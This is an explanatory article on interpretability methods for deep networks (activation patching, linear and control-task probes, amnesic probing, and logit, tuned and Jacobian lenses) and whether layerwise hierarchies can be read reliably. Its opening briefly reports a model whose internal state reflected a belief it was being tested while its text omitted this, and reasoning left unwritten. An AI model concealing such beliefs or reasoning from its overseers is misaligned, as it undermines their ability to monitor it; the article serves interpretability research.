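# How deep networks reach a decision layer by layer, and how reliably that structure can be read from their representations

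## Layers, representations and three kinds of hierarchy

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of numerical steps called layers. Engineers choose the general form of each layer, but training on examples sets the numbers inside it, called weights. A network can therefore correctly label a photograph "husky" without its builders knowing how it reached that label. Interpretability researchers look for an explanation in the numbers the network computes between input and output. They want to know whether the decision has a structure, with some parts settled early and others late, or some parts built from others. They also want to know whether the structure they find is present in the network or produced by their method. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, classify this work as "representation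 analysis", which requires access to a network's internals but no change to its design.

Much of the current demand for reading networks' representations comes from AI safety. A language model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its action, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that found cases where the model's internal state reflected a belief that it was being tested but its text didn't mention this.

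### One pass through a network

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) examined ViT-B/16, an image classifier that is a transformer, the design also used in most current language models. The network cuts the husky photograph, 224 pixels on a side, into 196 square patches and gives each patch a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise those lists in turn. An activation is the list for one patch at one layer, such as the 768 numbers for the patch with the husky's left ear after layer 5. One photograph produces almost two million such numbers, including those in the lists before the first layer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of patches. For instance, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

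Each layer of a transformer adds something to the list it receives and passes on the sum. In a simplified version of the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer 5 does this:

h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅

Here h₄ is the vector (the list of numbers) that comes out of layer 4. The term a₅ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other patches or words, and m₅ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel between layers, even distant ones. For example, if layer 2 adds information about the outline of the ear, layer 11 can still use it. The paper also reports hints that some components delete what earlier ones added. This makes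 it harder to tell which layer does what, because a property found at layer 11 may have been in the stream since layer 2, and one that is missing there may have been used by earlier layers and then deleted.

An activation with 768 entries is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 768 numbers, scaled to length one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the activation extends along the direction. If the network has a direction for fur, patches of husky coat will score high on it and patches of snow will score low. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" to mean a meaningful, interpretable representation, such as a detector for edges or for ears. Sometimes a single neuron, one unit of a layer, represents a feature. There is no particular reason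 to expect a single entry of the residual stream to do so, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how many features are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some are, from a strong one, that all or the vast majority are. The weak hypothesis has practical support, since adding a direction to the activations can induce the matching behaviour and subtracting it can suppress it. The strong hypothesis must account for exceptions such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) mentions. Directions can also drift from layer to layer, so a researcher who finds the direction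 for "dog" at layer 6 can't assume that it will be the same at layer 9.

After the last layer, a language model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is called the unembedding step. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", "Rome" gets the highest probability. An image classifier ends in much the same way, but its matrix has one row per class. For the husky photograph, "husky" should score higher than "wolf" and "sled". Some researchers apply the unembedding step early, to the vector from a middle layer, and call this a lens.

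### Changing an activation to see what depends on it

Finding a fur direction shows that the representation contains information about fur. To test whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes part or all of the information in an activation. The crudest version overwrites the activation with zeros, and a milder one overwrites it with its average over many inputs. A third version removes one direction and leaves the rest: if w is a unit vector in that direction and h is the activation, the new activation is h − (h·w)w. Sanghavi did this with a direction for the distance between camera and surface, which came from a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations. At layer 8, the probe's average error rose from about 0.88 to 1.60 metres, while removing random directions left it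 almost unchanged. An increase was to be expected, because the probe uses only that direction and must return the same estimate for every patch once it is removed. The test doesn't show whether the classifier needs distance to name what is in the picture.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the prompts affects the prediction. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at the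 word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on the Colosseum prompt. The prediction changed from Rome to Paris, although the unembedding step, applied to that activation, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

Patching finds different things depending on the pair of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model stores the language of the text, but might not show where it recalls the city. With photographs, patching from a wolf into the husky would locate the features that differ between the two animals and miss any they share, such as fur.

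The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a network answers "husky" only when it detects both pointed ears and a pale face mask. Copying the ear activation from a husky run into a beagle run doesn't change the answer, because the mask is still missing, but copying the beagle's ear activation into the husky run stops the network from answering "husky". If either feature were enough, the first copy would change the answer and the second would not. Copying into the beagle run tests whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, while copying into the husky run tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Some networks also have backup components that partly compensate when a researcher disables the usual one, making it look less important than it is.

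### Three things people mean by a hierarchy

Depth order is a claim about layers, for example that the activations separate fur from snow at layer 3, dogs from cats at layer 6, and huskies from malamutes at layer 9. A category tree is a claim about concepts. It says that a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, and that the network's representation reflects this, for instance by giving huskies and beagles a shared "dog" component. Composition is a claim about computation, for example that the network computes "husky" from earlier features such as the ears, the mask and the thick coat.

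These hierarchies can differ within one network, though people probably confuse them because they would coincide in a tidy one. A network could encode "dog" and "husky" in the same layer, as two directions in one vector, which would give it a category tree with no depth order. Or "dog" could appear at layer 6 and "husky" at layer 9 without the network computing one from the other, if both drew on ears and fur from layer 4, so layer order alone doesn't prove composition. Part-whole relations also differ from category relations, since an ear is part of a husky but not a kind of husky. The only firm link is that composition requires some order of computation, because in a single pass a feature can't feed into one that the network has already computed.

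Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, sketched how one vector might represent both categories and parts. Some components would be general, with similar values for all mammals, and others specific enough to separate Indian from African elephants. The vector would have a section for each level from part to whole, and each section would have its own components ranging from general to specific. Hinton did not build a working system, but his point that categories needn't form a tree applies to any network. Dogs, for example, share many properties with other canines, such as wolves, and many others with other pets, such as cats.

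Neuroscientists have had trouble with the word "hierarchy" for longer. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, distinguished at least four uses of it that don't match. Their main case is a famous wiring diagram of the monkey's visual system. The diagram sorts brain areas by the layers of cortex in which their connections start and end, though viewers often take it to show how many steps each area lies from the eye. Hundreds of thousands of different arrangements satisfy the sorting rule equally well, so even under that rule the diagram isn't the only possible hierarchy.

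### Edges, textures, parts, objects

The best-known hierarchy in deep learning comes from early work on vision, and it combines depth order with composition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To see what a unit had responded to, they set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. They did this for the nine strongest responses in each of a random sample of feature maps (each map is one detector applied across the whole image). Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as dogs and keyboards, in many poses.

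Covering parts of a photograph showed that some of this affected the network's answer. When a grey square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball stayed visible, the answer became "tennis ball". That is decent evidence for a depth order in one network. The evidence for composition is weaker, because finding a dog-face detector in layer 4 and a dog detector in layer 5 suggests, but does not prove, that the first feeds the second.

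In a convolutional network, an early unit covers only a small window of the image, so only later layers can detect a whole dog. Networks in general don't have to follow this order, because ordinary training rewards only the final answer, and attention in a vision transformer spans the whole image from the first layer. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found a similar progression in four vision transformers. Neurons were labelled automatically by matching the images that excite each one to a list of 20,000 common words. Colours were the main category in the first layer but had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants were most common. The count includes only the roughly two fifths of neurons whose labels passed a quality threshold, so it doesn't describe the rest of each layer.

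The evidence for a parts stage is weaker. According to *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), detectors for object parts emerged much less in a network trained to recognise scenes than in one trained to detect objects. Whether a network detects ears before it identifies a husky may therefore depend on the task it was trained on.

### What "reliably" would require

Suppose someone reports that a network decides on "dog" at layer 6 and "husky" at layer 9, and uses the first decision to make the second. This claim should pass four tests before anyone treats it as a fact about how such networks decide.

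1. The result stays the same when the researcher retrains the tool. Many methods involve training a second model, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations into features), from a random starting point, and a fresh start should give the same features at the same layers.
2. It stays the same when the inputs change. If huskies on grass give a different answer from huskies on snow, the "husky" feature may be a snow feature.
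3. It stays the same when someone retrains the network with the same design and data but another random seed. A hierarchy that fails here may still be true of the first network, as a fact about one training run.
4. It yields a prediction about an intervention, and the prediction comes true. If "husky" depends on "dog", then removing "dog" at layer 6 should weaken "husky" at layer 9, by roughly the amount the researcher stated beforehand.

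The intervention test is harder to pass than it sounds, because an explanation can match every patching result used to build it and still fail on the next one. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give a small example. Component A, with output a, feeds component B, with output b, and a₀ is the normal value of a. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output as b = ma + c. When the researcher patches B, a stays at a₀. The expression (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is therefore zero in every state these experiments reach, so one can add any multiple of it to an explanation without changing the fit. The resulting explanations differ only in states that patching one component at a time never produces.

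In real networks, components can interact less than the algebra allows. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing interventions on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit selects which of two names should complete a sentence. Changing an upstream attention head (one of several attention units running in parallel in a layer) altered the effect of a downstream head by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They call the result exploratory, though a replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, gave the same result.

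## What a probe can read from each layer

To check a claim such as "dog at layer 6, husky at layer 9", a researcher can train a probe on each layer's activations and see where it starts to succeed. The procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze the network, so that the experiment can't change its weights.
2. Run a few thousand labelled photographs through it and save each one's activation at layer l.
3. Train the probe to predict the label, say "dog" or "not dog", from that activation alone.
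4. Measure its accuracy on new photographs, repeat for every layer, and plot accuracy against depth.

In its simplest form, the probe is linear and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation, W has one row of weights for each label, b has one constant for each label, and p gives the labels' probabilities. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, so the probe can only add up evidence along a few directions. It can't, for instance, predict "husky" only when exactly one of two features is present.

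Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. This regularity surprised them because training directly optimizes only the final layer's output.

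Later layers improve the format of the information about the photograph, not the amount. Each layer works from the output of the one before, so it can lose information but not add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside the same file as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. So if a probe fails to find "dog" at layer 3, that layer may still contain the information in a form that later layers can decode.

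In a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, the probe's error still fell from 8% to 2% with depth, so a researcher needs an untrained network for comparison before attributing such a drop to training. Early layers are awkward to probe because they are so large. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio therefore averaged each channel over the whole image, which leaves only three numbers at the input and probably accounts for some of the early error. However, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, with no local minima that trap the optimizer, so retraining it from a new random start should give the same accuracy.

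Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, combined linear probes with masking to find which parts of the image a layer's features respond to, because accuracy alone doesn't show this. Suppose the probe's score for "husky" is 3 when the ears and the face mask are both visible, 1 with only the ears, 0.5 with only the mask and 0 with neither. The joint effect of ears and mask is then 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. In most of the networks they tested, early and middle layers picked up the combinations that the final output depends on, along with many redundant ones, which later layers removed.

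### The BERT pipeline

The best-known depth order in language comes from BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in missing words. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, and then worked out the meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) argued that BERT's layers follow the same sequence. The paper probed for eight properties and summarised the depth of each with two statistics.

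The centre of gravity comes from a probe that receives a weighted sum of all layers and learns the weights during training. If layer l has weight s(l) and the weights add up to one, the centre of gravity is the sum of l × s(l) over all layers. A high value means that the probe draws mostly on late layers.

The expected layer comes from a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(l) is the gain in score from adding layer l, then

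expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

For example, if a four-layer network's probes score 60 with the word embeddings alone and then 80, 90, 90 and 95, the gains are 20, 10, 0 and 5. The expected layer is (1×20 + 2×10 + 3×0 + 4×5) / 35, or about 1.7.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer version, but individual sentences could depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, then relabelled it an organisation, the sports team, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues interpret this as the network using a higher-level decision to revise a lower-level one. The sequence fits that interpretation but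 doesn't prove it, since something else in the sentence could have changed both labels.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.319, well within chance for eight tasks). They also objected to the expected layer itself, because a task that gained equally from all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5 even though nothing in particular happens there. The three most semantic tasks come close to this pattern. All eight tasks made their largest gain in the first four layers, and six of them made it in the first. The expected layer may therefore rank tasks by how widely their gains spread rather than by where the model does the relevant processing. The spread alone correlated with the pipeline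 order almost as well (−0.869).

Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns which layers and words to draw on for each sentence. They trained it on ten tasks with 20 random seeds. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.503, but dropped to 0.134 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Retraining the probe with a different seed also changed how much the best layer varied across sentences. On a task about swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

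The choice of sentences matters at least as much. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings and then sorted the test examples by context length, the distance between the words that an answer depends on. At every length, the expected layer was lower for grammatical dependencies than for named entities. But the order reverses if the dependencies in the data are long and the names are short. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven tasks.

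Surface properties are easiest to read in BERT's lower layers, but syntax and meaning overlap too much for layer number to separate them. Even a single stage of the pipeline can spread over several layers. When Niu and colleagues probed for the depth of a sentence's parse tree, the probe relied on prepositions at around layer 3 and on nouns at around layer 7.

### One decision tree per layer

A probe can also be a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits. People can read trees, so a tree for each layer could be a good way to show how a decision develops. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, tried this on simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. The units in these networks output either zero or a positive number, so each one is off or on. In a layer of 100 units, every image becomes a string of 100 zeros and ones.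 Mouton and Davel labelled each distinct string with the majority class of the images that produced it, then fitted a standard decision tree in which each split tests one unit. To classify a new image, they ran it through the network, recorded its string at the chosen layer and followed the tree.

These are the results for a network with ten hidden layers, averaged over three training runs:

| Layer | Distinct on/off patterns among 55,000 training images | Splits in the tree | Tree's accuracy on new images |
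|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

From layer 4 or 5 onwards, the trees score nearly as well as networks of this width, which scored between 97.8% and 98.2%. By layer 7 the trees are down to nine splits, the minimum needed to separate ten digits. In this network, then, most of the separation between digits happens in the early layers, and the last five layers add very little.

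But the network computes all 100 units of a layer at once and passes on weighted sums of their values, without branching as these trees do. The algorithm that fits a tree sets the order of its splits. The trees also lack information that the network uses. At the fifth layer of a narrower network, with 20 units per layer, four odd-looking 5s had the same on/off pattern as 3,221 images of 3s. A tree must give all of these images the same label, yet the network classified its training images correctly, so it must have used the sizes of the activations. Mouton and Davel accept that the trees only approximate the network, but they cite the similar accuracy of the two as evidence of a close match. This evidence is weak, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

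The trees also don't show composition across layers or a hierarchy of categories. The algorithm fits each tree separately, so the layer-6 tree doesn't build on the layer-5 tree. The first split at layer 10 separates the zeros from the other nine digits because one unit is on only for zeros, but this doesn't make those nine digits a category.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Because a probe is itself trained, a powerful one can learn a task that the network never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose the real task is to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always get tag 17 and "runs" always tag 3, whatever the sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe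 can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model older than BERT. The table compares linear probes with an MLP probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. The control accuracies in the last two rows can be calculated from the other two columns.

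| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The MLP is very slightly the more accurate probe, but it can memorise random tags almost as well as it learns real ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy for an overpowered probe, didn't help here.

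Part-of-speech probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer-1 probe is more accurate because it recognises individual words, which is easier close to the input. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure, and this makes it harder to say at what depth the network represents them.

Selectivity has critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation, but an activation that identifies the word is enough to look up its random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing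 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey both the probe and the labels, so memorising makes the message longer. This also removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand. Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the property may be present even if the probe's score can't establish it.

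### Removing what the probe reads

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. They fitted a linear probe for a property, projected its directions out of the activations, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the edited activations. Because removing any large set of directions makes predictions worse, they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

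With all words visible in the input, BERT's last layer predicted the right word 94% of the time. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information left word prediction at 94%, so word prediction evidently didn't depend on it at that layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the same removal lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point, so the importance of phrase boundaries depends somewhat on the task.

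Elazar and colleagues also repeated the test layer by layer. With the words visible, probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where word prediction fell by 41 points. The pipeline account places part of speech near the bottom of the network. Some of the difference may arise because later layers restored most of the information after a removal in the first seven layers, while few layers remain to restore it after a removal at layer 11.

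The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it can remove correlated properties along with the target. Many researchers also use a version that takes less compute and deletes only the probe's direction, as in the test of camera distance in the previous section. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this isn't enough to remove a property. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read y from the second entry.

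After Jiang removed one direction from small models, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On two tasks that require a running tally of the input, deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%, as if the model did not use the information. But deleting up to 100 directions removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 4%.

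Jiang compared the two measurements across layers in pretrained models fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested. In Pythia-160M, a small transformer, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 98.8%, but deleting the probe's direction did the most harm four layers earlier. The same gap appeared in the other two pretrained models. Jiang argues that deleting one direction measures how fragile a layer is, not whether the model needs the information. Neither peak therefore shows where the model counts the brackets.

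### Probes on more recent models

Researchers now probe language models for properties of their reasoning as well as for grammar. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) tried to predict how much written reasoning a model would need for a maths problem before it wrote any. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. For each problem, they sampled 100 chains of reasoning, interrupted them every 16 tokens up to 256, and recorded how often the model could already give the right answer. They then trained an MLP probe at each layer to predict those 16 success rates from the activation for the question alone.

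Probes on layers 12 to 17 gave the best predictions, which suggests that the most useful signal is in the middle of the network. But Brown and colleagues tuned each layer's probe separately and allowed it up to three hidden layers, so some of the difference between layers may come from the probes.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore compares them with control probes trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in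 Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 scored higher than their controls.

For some purposes, a probe's predictions only need to be good, whether or not the model uses the information the probe finds. Brown and colleagues used their predictions to give harder problems more tokens for reasoning, which raised accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points for the same total number of tokens.

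## Translating middle layers into words

A probe detects only the property in its training labels, so a researcher has to suspect that a layer represents "dog" before looking for it. A lens needs no labels and turns a middle-layer activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a lens on its middle layers ranks "spider" among the top tokens.

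### One formula for three lenses

In the residual stream, the final vector z is the activation at layer l plus everything that later layers add:

z = hₗ + (additions from later layers)

The unembedding step turns z into probabilities. A lens has only hₗ to work with, so it needs a substitute for the missing additions. The three main lenses share one formula, in which U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's own final rescaling:

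lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ stay the same for every input. The lenses differ in how they set them:

| Lens | Aₗ | bₗ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix, which leaves hₗ unchanged | 0 | Layer l uses the same coordinates as the last layer |
| Tuned lens | Learned | Learned | Whatever best predicts the output is what the layer represents |
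| Jacobian lens | Average derivative of z with respect to hₗ | 0 | The average effect of small changes shows what the layer represents |

The logit lens (2020) ignores what later layers add. It is exact at the last layer and usually close just before it. Further back, it works only if a direction that means "Rome" at the end already means "Rome" there, and this varies between models. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, the method does poorly on the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which may explain why such a crude method works at all.

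The tuned lens corrects each layer's activations with a learned matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) froze each model and trained Aₗ and bₗ to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. According to the documentation for their software, *Tuned Lens*, activations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, all of which a matrix and a vector can undo. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and less biased than the logit lens. But its training rewards any correlation that helps predict the output. If "spider" in the middle layers tends to lead to "8" at the end, the lens can learn to show "8" for those layers instead of "spider", the intermediate step the researcher wanted to see.

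Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Each entry here gives the change in one number of z when one number of hₗ increases very slightly. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

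The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Because t′ includes later positions, the lens also picks up words the model might output later. Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens the least useful of the three for finding unstated steps, because it tended to predict the model's output instead. The logit lens showed much of what the J-lens did, but less reliably in earlier layers.

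### A rotated layer in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two numbers in each activation and two words in its vocabulary, and omits the rescaling. The first entry of z is the score for "Rome" and the second is the score for "Paris". Layer 6 stores the same information rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so "Rome" lies along (0, 1) and "Paris" along (−1, 0). The later layers rotate it back, sending any activation (x, y) to (y, −x).

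Now let h₆ = (−1, 3).

- The model computes z = (3, 1) and gives "Rome" a probability of 88%.
- The logit lens reads the scores −1 and 3 directly from h₆ and gives "Paris" 98%.
- The J-lens takes the derivative of the later layers, which is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying h₆ by it gives (3, 1), and so 88% for "Rome".

The later layers add (4, −2) to the residual stream, and the logit lens leaves this out. A tuned lens could learn the same rotation from examples and would also be right. Both corrections are perfect here only because the later layers treat every input the same way. In a real model, what those layers do depends on the prompt, so a single matrix per layer can only approximate it.

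### Why the Jacobian lens takes an average

In the spider prompt, pushing a middle activation towards "spider" should make "8" more likely, because later layers use the animal to find the number of legs. A derivative from this prompt alone would therefore combine what the activation represents with how later layers use it.

Suppose the same push raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. It also raises the score of one other word by 3, a different word in each prompt ("8" in the first, "web" in the second, "venom" in the third, and so on). In the first prompt, "8" gains more than "spider", but averaged over all ten, "spider" gains 1 and "8" gains only 0.3.

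A few prompts seem to be enough to fit a useful lens. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens fitted on 10 prompts was almost as good as one fitted on 1,000. Even a single prompt gave a respectable lens, because it averages over many pairs of positions. Fitting the basic J-lens involves no random starting point, so refitting it on the same prompts gives the same matrix. Lenses fitted on different prompts could still give different readings of a particular activation, even if they score equally well overall.

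### The J-space

Multiplying U by Jₗ gives one direction in activation space for each token, called a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding together a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. They describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary. The J-space is not a subspace in the usual sense, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the J-lens vectors can span the entire space. To split an activation, they find the nearest point in the J-space and treat the difference as the part outside it.

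The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that it works like a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a shared store that many separate processes can use. Their main evidence comes from changing the J-space part of the activations.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Let s and a be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let c₁ and c₂ be the activation's coordinates along them. A swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves everything else as it was:

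h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)s + (c₁ − c₂)a

When the researchers did this at every position in the spider prompt, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". They also tried a rhyming couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". The model had planned to end the next line with "fight", and wrote "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

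For 50 two-step questions like the spider one, they picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This test is more demanding than ablation because the model has to switch to a particular new answer, while ablation usually tests only whether the old one gets worse.

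J-lens vectors are defined by their effects on the output, so some of the simpler experiments, such as one in which the model thinks of a sport and then names it, may only show an effect that the definition guarantees. This is less of a concern for the two-step questions, because the "spider" vector is defined by its connection to the word "spider", not to the number 8. The vector could still contain a bit of "8" by accident, but swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, by a median of about 17%, which is evidence against this explanation.

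Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for the unspoken steps without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same step and subtracting the average for all steps. They split each direction into a J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. These are the results on 90 two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Matching answer became the top choice |
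|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the step's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder acts mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

If many processes use the J-space, swapping one concept for another there should change the answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

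### What survives without the J-space

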